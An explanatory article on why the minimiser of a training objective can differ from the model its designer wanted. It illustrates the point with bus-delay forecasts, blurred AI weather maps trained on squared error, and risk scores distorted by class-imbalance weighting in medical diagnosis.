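# When the best solution to a training objective is not the model its designer wanted

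## What a training objective asks for, and what its designer has in mind

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown from something known, such as tomorrow's rainfall from today's air pressure, or a diagnosis from an X-ray. Most such rules now come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the rule until it fits past records. A designer picks a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known, and a training algorithm searches for the rule with the lowest average penalty on those records. The formula and the records together make up the training objective.

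People were making predictions from records long before computers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 turned Breslau's records of births and deaths into a table for estimating a person's odds of dying within the year, which could be used to price annuities. By the book's account, the statistician Abraham Wald first treated classification as a problem of optimal choice in 1939, where the task is to find the rule that does best when all the probabilities are known.

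The rule that scores best on the training objective may not be the rule the designer wanted. This can happen even with unlimited data and a perfect search, and it has happened with systems as different as weather models and chat assistants. Explaining why requires some terms, mostly from statistics.

### Loss and risk

Call the known information X, the outcome Y and the predictor f, so that f(X) is the prediction. A loss is a number for how bad one prediction is, given what happened. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss, which Hardt and Recht write, in slightly different letters, as

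R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E stands for the average over every pair of X and Y that could turn up, with likelier pairs counting for more. In practice nobody can compute this average, because nobody knows the distribution from which the pairs come. Training therefore works with the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples that the designer actually holds:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

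For any one fixed predictor, the empirical risk approaches the risk as n grows.

A predictor with the lowest possible risk is a minimiser, or optimum. If any function of the inputs is allowed, statisticians call the minimiser the Bayes-optimal predictor and its risk the Bayes risk. An optimal predictor can still be inaccurate. Hardt and Recht give the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a marine snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Using rings alone, the rule with the fewest errors picks the sex that is more common among snails with that many rings, which is male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. This rule is still often wrong, because the two sexes have much the same spread of ring counts.

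The snails also illustrate how to find a Bayes-optimal predictor in general. Averaging over all pairs comes to the same thing as averaging over the outcomes for one fixed input, and then averaging the results over the inputs:

R(f) = E[ E[loss(f(X), Y) | X] ]

Since f may be any function, its value at seven rings doesn't restrict its value at eight. We can therefore pick the answer with the lowest expected loss for each input separately. *Risk Minimizers*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, uses the same step. That leaves only the problem of finding the answer with the lowest expected loss for a single distribution of outcomes.

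### One bus, three best forecasts

Suppose a bus is on time with probability 0.4, and five minutes late or thirty minutes late with probability 0.3 each. An app can show only one number as its forecast. The table gives the expected loss of four candidate forecasts under three common losses: squared error (the square of the error in minutes), absolute error (the size of the error in minutes) and zero-one loss (0 if the forecast is exactly right, 1 otherwise).

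| Forecast (minutes late) | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 277.5 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 197.5 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| 10.5 | 167.25 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 547.5 | 19.5 | 0.7 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.5 minutes. The delay is never 10.5 minutes, so an app with this forecast is wrong every morning. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 5 minutes. Zero-one loss is lowest at the mode, the most likely value, 0 minutes.

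The squared-error result takes two lines. Write m for the mean of Y and c for the forecast:

E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + 2(m − c) · E[Y − m] + (m − c)²

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (m − c)²

The middle term is zero because Y − m averages to zero. Only (m − c)² depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when c = m. With inputs, the same argument applies at each x, so the Bayes-optimal predictor under squared error is the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x]. The remaining variance, 167.25 for this bus, is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no learning algorithm can remove. Maddison calls it the Bayes error in *Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a University of Toronto lecture.

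Raising the forecast slightly increases the absolute error on mornings when the bus is no later than the forecast and reduces it on the others. When the forecast is between 0 and 5 minutes, 40% of mornings lie at or below it, so raising it reduces the expected error. Beyond 5 minutes the share is 70%, so raising it increases the expected error. Because only these shares matter, extreme outcomes have little effect on the median. If the thirty-minute delay were a three-hour one, the median would still be 5, while the mean would rise to 55.5. Expected zero-one loss is one minus the probability of the forecast value, so the most likely value minimizes it.

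Which of the three forecasts is correct depends on what it is used for. A depot manager who wants the total delay over a month should have the mean, because means add up. A passenger who asks about an ordinary morning probably wants something closer to the median. If she has a train to catch twenty minutes later, she needs the 0.3, which no single number of minutes can give her.

A loss function that doesn't match the purpose of a forecast can produce absurd rankings. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. One knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true conditional mean every day, another always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. Under squared error, the informed forecaster did best, with an average loss of 5.07, against 7.61 for the constant 0.05 and 22.73 for the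 constant 5. Under absolute error, the constant 0.05 did slightly better than the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97). Under absolute percentage error, which is the miss divided by the actual value, the informed forecaster's loss was about eighteen times that of the constant 0.05.

Her knowledge was sound, and if she had used it to forecast the conditional median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, her absolute error would have been 0.86, the lowest of all. The best way to minimize percentage error is to forecast a number as close to zero as possible, whatever the state of the market. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error to judge forecasts.

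Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the loss in advance or naming the summary one wants and then using a loss that has this summary as its optimum. A designer who knows exactly which summary she wants can't always take the second option, because some summaries have no such loss. Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, notes that zero-one loss works for the mode of counts, but that no loss has the mode as its optimum across all continuous distributions. According to Gneiting, the same problem arises with conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of how bad the bad cases are.

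### Proper losses and calibration

The passenger with the train would be better off with the whole distribution: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3. Losses exist for forecasts of this kind too. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if it is lowest only then. In symbols, with Q for the true distribution, P for any distribution the model might report and S for the expected loss, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write

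S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

The idea comes from meteorology. By their account, Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a forecaster could not improve by being dishonest, and John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, was the first to state the general condition clearly, in 1956.

A standard example is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. Minimising it is the same thing as maximum likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a probability distribution to data. To see that it is proper for a yes-or-no event, let p be the true probability that the bus is late and q the probability that the model reports. The expected loss is

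L(q) = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

Its derivative, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, which is the minimum. For this bus, p is 0.6. A report of 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.673 (in natural logarithms), and a report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.984. The expected loss for a report of 1 is infinite, because the bus has a 0.4 chance of being on time.

Absolute error fails the same test. If Y is 1 when the bus is late and 0 when it is not, the expected value of |Y − q| is 0.6 − 0.2q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. A model that minimised it would report that the bus is certain to be late, even though it is on time two mornings in five. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on this result, in which the optimum is always 0 or 1, whichever outcome is more likely. ETH Zurich's one-page table *Population minimizers of different loss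 functions* draws a similar distinction among four classification losses. Log loss and squared error yield probability estimates, while zero-one loss and the hinge loss used in support vector machines yield only the more likely of the two classes.

Waghmare and Ziegel also give the version with inputs, in which a loss is strictly proper exactly when the true conditional distribution of Y given X is the unique minimiser of the risk. So if a designer wants the true probabilities of the recorded outcome, in the population from which the records come, those probabilities are the optimum of a strictly proper loss. She may still be disappointed with that optimum if she cared about some other outcome or population.

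The guarantee applies only to the optimum. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper losses can rank the same two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with infinite data. So the choice among proper losses still matters for any model that falls short of the optimum.

Calibration is a weaker property than reporting the true conditional probabilities, and people often confuse the two. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it says they will. In the teaching notes' example, it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast gives a 90% chance of snow. Suppose that a third of mornings are wet, and that the bus is late on 90% of wet mornings and 45% of dry ones, which makes 60% overall. An app that gives a 60% chance of a late bus every morning is calibrated, and so is one that gives 90% on wet mornings and 45% on dry ones. The first has an expected log loss of 0.673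 and the second 0.567, so log loss favours the second app even though both are calibrated. A model that minimises a strictly proper loss will be calibrated on the population it was fitted to, but a calibrated model may have ignored nearly everything in its inputs.

### Excess risk and the gap

The intended model is the predictor the designer has in mind, and usually nobody writes it down. The gap is the difference between the intended model and the predictor that minimises the training objective. Both are ideal predictors, and training may produce neither.

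Excess risk is about the model that does come out. It is the amount by which the trained model's risk exceeds the Bayes risk. To split it up, let F be the set of functions that the model can represent, and consider four predictors: f*, the Bayes-optimal one; f_F, the one with the lowest risk within F; fₙ, the one within F with the lowest empirical risk on the n training examples; and f̂, the one at which the training algorithm actually stops. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the standard decomposition as

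R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(fₙ)] + [R(fₙ) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises when the search stops before it finds the best fit. The middle bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having a limited sample, say twenty mornings of records, instead of the whole distribution. The last is the approximation error. If delays peak at rush hour and the model is limited to a straight line through the day, no fit will reproduce the peak. Textbook treatments long covered only approximation and estimation. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the effect of approximate optimisation to the theory.

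The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues mark all three brackets as nonnegative. The predictor fₙ is best on the training examples but not necessarily on the population, so a search that stops early sometimes finds a predictor with lower risk. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures optimisation error on the empirical risk, where it cannot be negative. As a result, its version is an upper bound on the excess risk rather than an equation.

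A larger model lowers the approximation error, more data lower the estimation error, and longer training lowers the optimisation error. These remedies can conflict. Maddison explains that a richer class of functions comes closer to the optimum but is also more sensitive to chance features of a particular training set. Bottou and Bousquet find that the trade-off is different when computing time, rather than data, is scarce. Still, engineers know how to reduce excess risk, and much of the progress in machine learning has consisted of doing so.

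None of this changes the gap between f* and the intended model, because the loss and the data distribution determine f* before anyone chooses a model or hardware. Better training brings the model closer to f*, which can take it further from the intended model. Suppose the designer of the bus app would have chosen the median, 5 minutes, if anyone had asked her, but she trains with squared error out of habit. After a short run, the model forecasts 8 minutes. Its excess risk is (8 − 10.5)² = 6.25, and its forecast is 3 minutes from the one she wanted. She trains it for longer, on more records, and the forecast settles at 10.5 minutes. The excess risk is now zero, but the forecast is 5.5 minutes from the one she wanted.

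Maier and colleagues make the general point with two scores for a model, the training objective and the developer's true goal. A bound on the excess risk does not limit the shortfall on the true goal, which could in principle be arbitrarily large even for a model that is nearly optimal in training. But the decomposition gives no reason to expect a large gap in any given case, and with the bus the gap is 5.5 minutes. One has to find out case by case how large the gap is and whether it does any harm. AI safety researchers use the term "outer alignment" when every optimal model does, or tries to do, what the designer wanted. Even knowing the risk minimum may not be enough to predict what training will produce, since many different predictors may come about equally close to it, a condition known as underspecification.

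### Where the designer's choices enter

The formula for the risk has few parts. Someone has to choose each one, often by accepting a default, and any of these choices can create a gap between the best solution to the objective and the model the designer wanted.

- **The loss.** Squared error has the mean as its optimum whether or not the mean is a possible outcome. For the bus this is a curiosity. For a weather map, where the prediction is a whole picture, it matters more.
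- **The weights.** A designer may count some errors more heavily than others, as people often do when they build models for rare diseases. The optimum then shifts, and so does the meaning of the number that the model reports.
- **The label.** Y is whatever someone recorded. Hardt and Recht call the creation of suitable labels an important step in applying machine learning to real problems. Spending on a patient's care may stand in for the patient's need, and the pooled judgements of many raters may stand in for what makes a good answer from a chat assistant.
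- **The data distribution.** The average in the risk runs over the world as it was when the records came in. Doctors had already treated the pneumonia patients in hospital records. Medical images carry marks that have to do with the hospital and not the disease. A language model learns from text that people wrote, whether or not it was true.
- **The finite sample.** Training minimises the empirical risk, and a predictor that does so exactly can be useless although the minimiser of the risk itself is fine. Image generators are the clearest case.

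## Weather forecasts: why squared error favours blurred maps

Weather services traditionally forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. A leading example is HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physical model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES takes about an hour to produce a ten-day forecast, while machine-learned models now take about a minute. Most of these models contain no physics equations and learn from archives how one state of the weather follows another.

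GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was among the first to match or beat HRES. It covers the globe with about a million grid points, some 28 km apart at the equator, and predicts 227 quantities at each, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it takes its own output as the next input. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The loss was the squared error at each grid point, averaged over all points and quantities, with different weights for different heights. Training forecasts covered a single six-hour step at first and twelve steps, or three days, by the end.

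GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), but its maps were smoother than real weather. Forecasters were used to physical models, which produce a plausible state of the atmosphere on every run, with fronts and storms of realistic strength. Squared error doesn't measure plausibility. It is lowest when the forecast at each grid point is the conditional mean (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given the input), and a map of these means may not look like any weather that could occur.

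### Rain at one of two sites

Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall at either site A or site B, with equal probability, and the other site will stay dry. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, added over both sites.

| Forecast for A and B (mm) | Error if it rains at A | Error if it rains at B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| (5, 5) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

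The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is (5, 5), even though it is the only one of the three that is certain to be wrong at both sites. The sharp forecast, (10, 0), always has the right total amount of rain and puts it in the right place half the time, but on average it does no better than a forecast of no rain. When the rain falls at B, the sharp forecast has an error of 100 for the rain it missed there and another 100 for the rain it put at A, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of no rain has an error of 100 wherever the rain falls.

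*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the double penalty was already a nuisance when people compared physical models. It does more harm in training, because a model can avoid the penalty by weakening features whose location it can't predict. The more predictable the location, the less the model weakens the feature. If site A had a 90% chance of the rain, the best forecast under squared error would be (9, 1), which is nearly sharp.

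Subich and colleagues derive the general rule. Let the real weather vary around its average with standard deviation 1 and the forecast with standard deviation s, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is lowest at s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (s = 1) has an expected error of 0.8, while a forecast with only 60% of that variation has 0.64. One can split a weather map into waves of different lengths, much as one splits a sound into pitches, and the rule then holds for each wavelength separately. Small features are generally harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so they lose the most.

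### How much GraphCast smooths

Subich and colleagues compared GraphCast's forecasts with the real weather of 2022 at each wavelength. The model smoothed out much of the fine detail in its first six-hour step, and the smoothing increased with lead time. Although the model's grid points are at most 28 km apart, by day five even waves about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy (the square of their amplitude).

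They also tracked a coarser version of GraphCast during training. For waves of about 400 km, the ratio of forecast amplitude to real amplitude stayed close to the correlation, as the formula predicts. The model first smoothed these waves away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Smoothing at long lead times increased again when training moved to longer forecasts. Lam and colleagues likewise found that training over more forecast steps made GraphCast more accurate at long lead times but also blurrier. So this blur is a property of the optimal forecast rather than excess risk, the error left when a model falls short of that optimum.

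GraphCast's five-day forecast placed Hurricane Ian, the strongest Atlantic storm of 2022, within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. Smoothing weakens a hurricane because the storm is small, but it largely preserves the winds that steer the storm, which extend over thousands of kilometres.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

If blurring weakens extremes, AI models should forecast record-breaking weather poorly. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that they do in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They collected every case in 2020 in which a grid point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. HRES had smaller errors on these cases than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated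 how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty neural networks have in predicting values beyond those in their training data.

Squared error would produce much of this pattern even in a model that extrapolates perfectly. A conditional mean averages the possible outcomes with and without a broken record, so it will usually be too mild when a record is broken. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same effect within physics-based forecasting. Besides HRES, which is a single run, ECMWF runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. On record-breaking heat, HRES was warmer than the average of those 50 runs in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error.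 Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, and conclude that a single physical run and a model trained on squared error forecast different things.

How one scores the forecasts matters too. Zhang is also among the authors of a later comparison, in which Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms for 2022. For heat records, over all lead times, they found:

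| Model | Records missed | False alarms, as a share of records forecast | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

A score that covers only the cases in which a record was broken ignores false alarms, and HRES generally does best on it. Biegert and colleagues also used a version of squared error that focuses on values beyond the record and counts false alarms. On that score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, since forecasting the mean is an optimal strategy under it, and it can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss.

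Blurring probably doesn't explain everything that Zhang and colleagues saw. They also raised and lowered all the forecasts by the same number of standard deviations, which should offset a general tendency to forecast too mildly. HRES still identified records better than GraphCast. The better test of the extrapolation theory is an AI model that learns from the same archive but does not forecast the mean. Such models now exist, and their results on record heat are discussed below.

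### Who should want the blurred map

For some purposes, (5, 5) is the right forecast. Someone who manages a reservoir fed by both sites needs expected values, like the depot manager who totals bus delays, and the sharp forecast would only add noise. GraphCast's advantage over HRES also does not come only from blurring. Lam and colleagues applied the best possible blurring filter to both models' forecasts, and GraphCast still outperformed HRES on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets.

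A blurred map can also contain a good deal of information about extremes. If 5 mm on the map always means an even chance of 10 mm, a user who knows this can recover the probability. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts, then scored the probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, even with thresholds at record level. But the paper fitted the conversion to the same data it used for scoring, so the result measures the models' potential rather than their performance on new forecasts.

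Without such a conversion, the map can mislead anyone whose decision depends on a threshold. If drains overflow at 8 mm, each site has a 50% chance of flooding, but the map of means shows no flood anywhere. The problem is worse for wind. If a gale is certain but equally likely to blow from the east or the west at the same speed, the average wind is zero and the map shows calm weather. Lam and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that the blurring might limit GraphCast's value for some applications.

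### A loss that keeps storms sharp

One remedy keeps the single map and changes the loss. At a given wavelength, let a be the amplitude in the forecast, b the amplitude in the real weather and c the correlation between the two. The squared error is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The second term is the cost of putting features in the wrong place, and a model can lower it simply by lowering a. Subich and colleagues replaced the product ab with the larger of the two squares:

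(a − b)² + 2 · max(a², b²) · (1 − c)

When a is below b, the second term no longer depends on a, so weakening a storm doesn't improve the score. The best amplitude is now the real one. In the two-site example, with the average of the sites and the difference between them as the two "waves", the forecasts (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie for the best score.

Subich and colleagues trained the finished GraphCast further on this loss, for about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They report that the finest scale at which the model is realistic improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the old forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy, and the second is the scale at which the new ones, at long lead times, begin to have more energy than real weather. The evidence from storms is easier to interpret. The new version's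 tropical cyclones were about as strong as those in ECMWF's own analyses, which are themselves slightly too weak, and its position errors for them were no larger than before. Surface wind extremes became more realistic, while temperature extremes were already realistic.

Sharpening the map increases its squared error. At a correlation of 0.6, restoring the full amplitude raises the expected error from 0.64 to 0.8. A user also cannot tell from a single sharp map which storms the model could locate and which it placed by guesswork.

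### Many maps instead of one

A set of forecasts like ECMWF's 50 physical runs avoids this problem. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble, and the share of its members with rain at a site serves as the probability of rain there. To train a machine-learned ensemble, designers need a loss for distributions, and a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that some quantity will be at most z, and let y be the value that occurs. Then

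CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity. The same score has a form that is easier to compute:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is their average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score of forecasts with more spread. At site A, a forecast with equal chances of 0 and 10 mm has a CRPS of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, whether or not it rains. A forecast of exactly 5 mm has a CRPS of 5, and a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 10 mm has the same CRPS on average. The blurred forecast therefore no longer has an advantage over the sharp one, and the forecast that gives the true probabilities scores better than both.

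Google DeepMind's FGN uses this score. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that during training the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from different random inputs. The loss at each site is

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

This version corrects for the small number of members, but it is zero whenever one of the two forecasts is exactly right, no matter how wrong the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduces an "almost fair" variant that avoids this problem and describes an ECMWF model trained with it. The model outperformed ECMWF's physical ensemble for most quantities and lead times in the medium range.

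GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, learns the distribution of whole maps by diffusion, which refines random noise into a map step by step. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that the model was more skilful than the physical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and better at forecasting extreme weather and tropical cyclones.

These ensembles test the extrapolation theory. Zhang and colleagues expected them to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data as GraphCast. Wessel and colleagues checked this for 2022 heat records, using the operational versions of both Google models. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of these records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its probabilities for records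 were still less accurate than those of the AI models.

The size of the AI ensembles' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Against weather stations, 50–52% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble sometimes did better. The study covers only one year and one variable. Still, if GraphCast's forecasts of records were too mild mainly because it could not extrapolate, these AI ensembles should have done much worse than the physical one, and on heat they did not.

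### The limits of scoring each site separately

The CRPS in these models also has a limitation, because it applies to one site at a time. In the two-site example, it rains at exactly one site. An ensemble could instead give each site a one-half probability of rain, independently of the other. A quarter of its members would then show rain at both sites and another quarter would show rain at neither, although both outcomes are impossible. Yet each site taken alone has the correct distribution, so the CRPS is 2.5 at each, the same as for an ensemble in which every member has rain at exactly one site. Training on this score therefore does not favour the correct ensemble.

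The difference matters to anyone downstream of both sites, because the true total is always 10 mm, while the independent ensemble gives a 25% chance of 20 mm. Applying the CRPS to the total reveals the error, since the correct ensemble scores 0 and the independent one scores 1.25. Alet and colleagues make the same point with a separate model for each location, where each model could minimise its own CRPS even though together they captured none of the connections between locations.

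FGN nevertheless reproduces joint patterns well. Its developers compared it with GenCast, whose training does target whole maps, on averages and maximums over regions from 120 km to 3,828 km across. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better for the averages and 7.5% better for the maximums. It was also 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on getting two components of the wind right together. FGN is larger than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks, but even a single smaller network, trained to predict only one step ahead, beat GenCast on almost everything.

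Alet and colleagues think the explanation lies in how randomness enters the model. At a given step, forecasts from one network differ only through a list of 32 random numbers that affects every location, while the output has 87 million values. The network therefore cannot vary each site independently, and the easiest way to get all the sites right may be to learn how they vary together. They offer this as speculation, and the two sites show that shared randomness does not guarantee the right joint pattern. If one coin toss decides the weather at both, independent rain is impossible, but the toss could still produce either rain at both sites or rain at neither, and the site-by-site score would be just as good.

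Some of FGN's humidity maps also show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Alet and colleagues suspect this happens because 32 numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighbouring places to vary together more than they do in reality.

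## Rare diseases: what happens to risk scores when errors are weighted by cost

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but in medicine the two rarely matter equally. An unnecessary scan takes up a healthy patient's afternoon and causes some worry, while a sick patient who is sent home can die. Designers of diagnostic models therefore often count missed cases more heavily in training. This changes which model is optimal, and its risk score is no longer the patient's probability of being ill.

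Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, gives designers a reason to weight errors by cost. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. The best available test divides them into 1,000 people with a risk of 5.5% and 9,000 with a risk of 0.5%. The last column of the table assumes a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

| Rule | Missed cases | False alarms | Errors | Cost |
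|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flag the 1,000 at higher risk | 45 | 945 | 990 | 5,400 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Only 1% of patients have the disease, so the rule with the fewest errors flags nobody and is 99% accurate. Flagging nobody minimizes errors whenever no patient's risk exceeds 50%, because each patient is then at least as likely to be healthy as sick. The test does separate sick patients from healthy ones, but this doesn't improve the accuracy of the best rule.

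This problem is called class imbalance, and the usual response is to weight the rare class more heavily or change the mix of patients in the training data. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the problem arises only when models are judged by accuracy. A model that reports probabilities does not need these corrections, because its user can set the threshold for flagging patients at a 1% risk as easily as at 50%.

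### What the weight does to the score

Most classifiers report a probability and train on log loss, whose optimum is the true probability however rare the disease. Write q for a patient's true risk and p for the score that the model reports (the bus example had these letters the other way round). If missed cases count w times, the expected loss is

L(p) = −w · q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The derivative is zero where wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives

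p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Put in terms of odds, the result is simpler. The odds of the score, p/(1 − p), are w times the true odds, q/(1 − q). For w = 99, the optimal scores are:

| True risk | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

A perfectly trained model would give the 10,000 people in the screening example an average score of 38%, although only 1% of them are ill. A hospital that added up the scores to plan its beds would prepare for about 3,800 patients instead of 100. The model would also give nearly the same score to patients with risks of 50% and 90%.

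### The same decisions from two cut-offs

If the designer only wants to flag the right patients, the weighted score works as well as the true probability. Flagging a patient with true risk q is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing the disease, wq, is at least the expected cost of a false alarm, 1 − q. This holds when q is at least 1/(1 + w), or 1% for w = 99. The weighted score reaches 50% under the same condition, so a cut-off of 0.5 on that score selects the same patients as a cut-off of 0.01 on the true probability. In the example, both flag the 1,000 people at higher risk.

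The two approaches give different results when somebody uses the score for a different decision. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, a doctor who treats at a risk of 10% or more is accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A clinic with a riskier treatment or fewer surgeons may accept fewer. Each clinic can set its own cut-off if the scores are true probabilities. But if the scores have a weight of 99 built in, a doctor who applies the 10% rule will treat everyone whose true risk is above about 0.11%, which in the screening example is all 10,000 people.

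Anyone who knows the weight can undo it:

q = p / (p + w · (1 − p))

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives versions of both formulas for any number of classes. But anyone using the model needs to know the weight to do the conversion, and a doctor can't tell from a score of 92% alone that it means a 10% chance of disease.

### Rebalanced data

Designers can also change the training data instead of the loss. Oversampling copies the records of sick patients until they are as numerous as those of healthy patients, and undersampling discards records of healthy patients until the numbers match. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates synthetic records by interpolating between those of real sick patients. Including a record 99 times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 99, so the formula above applies here. If 1% of patients are sick,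 balancing the classes multiplies the odds of every score by 99.

To measure the effect, van den Goorbergh and colleagues used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, a fifth of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the original training data and to three rebalanced versions. Balancing did not help the models to tell the tumours apart. In every version, a randomly chosen patient with cancer had a 79–80% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. (Statisticians call this chance the AUC, and it is 50% for a model that guesses.)

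With a cut-off of 50%, the models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing the data raised this to around 70% but caused more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the original training data, had a similar effect without rebalancing. The rebalanced models also greatly overestimated the risk. For doctors who would treat at a risk of 30% or more, following these models' scores was worse than treating nobody, when the unnecessary treatments were weighed against the cancers found.

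Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using several kinds of model. Rebalancing changed the AUC by a median of 0.01 or less, mostly for the worse, and made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

Both papers report a calibration intercept, the amount to add to the log-odds of every score to make the average predicted risk correct. It is zero for a model that is right on average and negative for one that overestimates risk. Since balancing multiplies the odds by the ratio of healthy to sick patients, the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that ratio. The table compares this prediction with the intercepts reported in the papers.

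| Data | Share with the condition | Predicted intercept | Measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated patients (same) | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours (same) | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease (Andersen and colleagues) | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.15 |
| Self-reported diabetes (same) | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |

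The close agreement suggests that these models overestimated risk because they had come near the optimum for the balanced data, so further training would not have helped. The value furthest from the prediction, −1.47, comes from SMOTE, which changes what the sick patients look like as well as how many there are.

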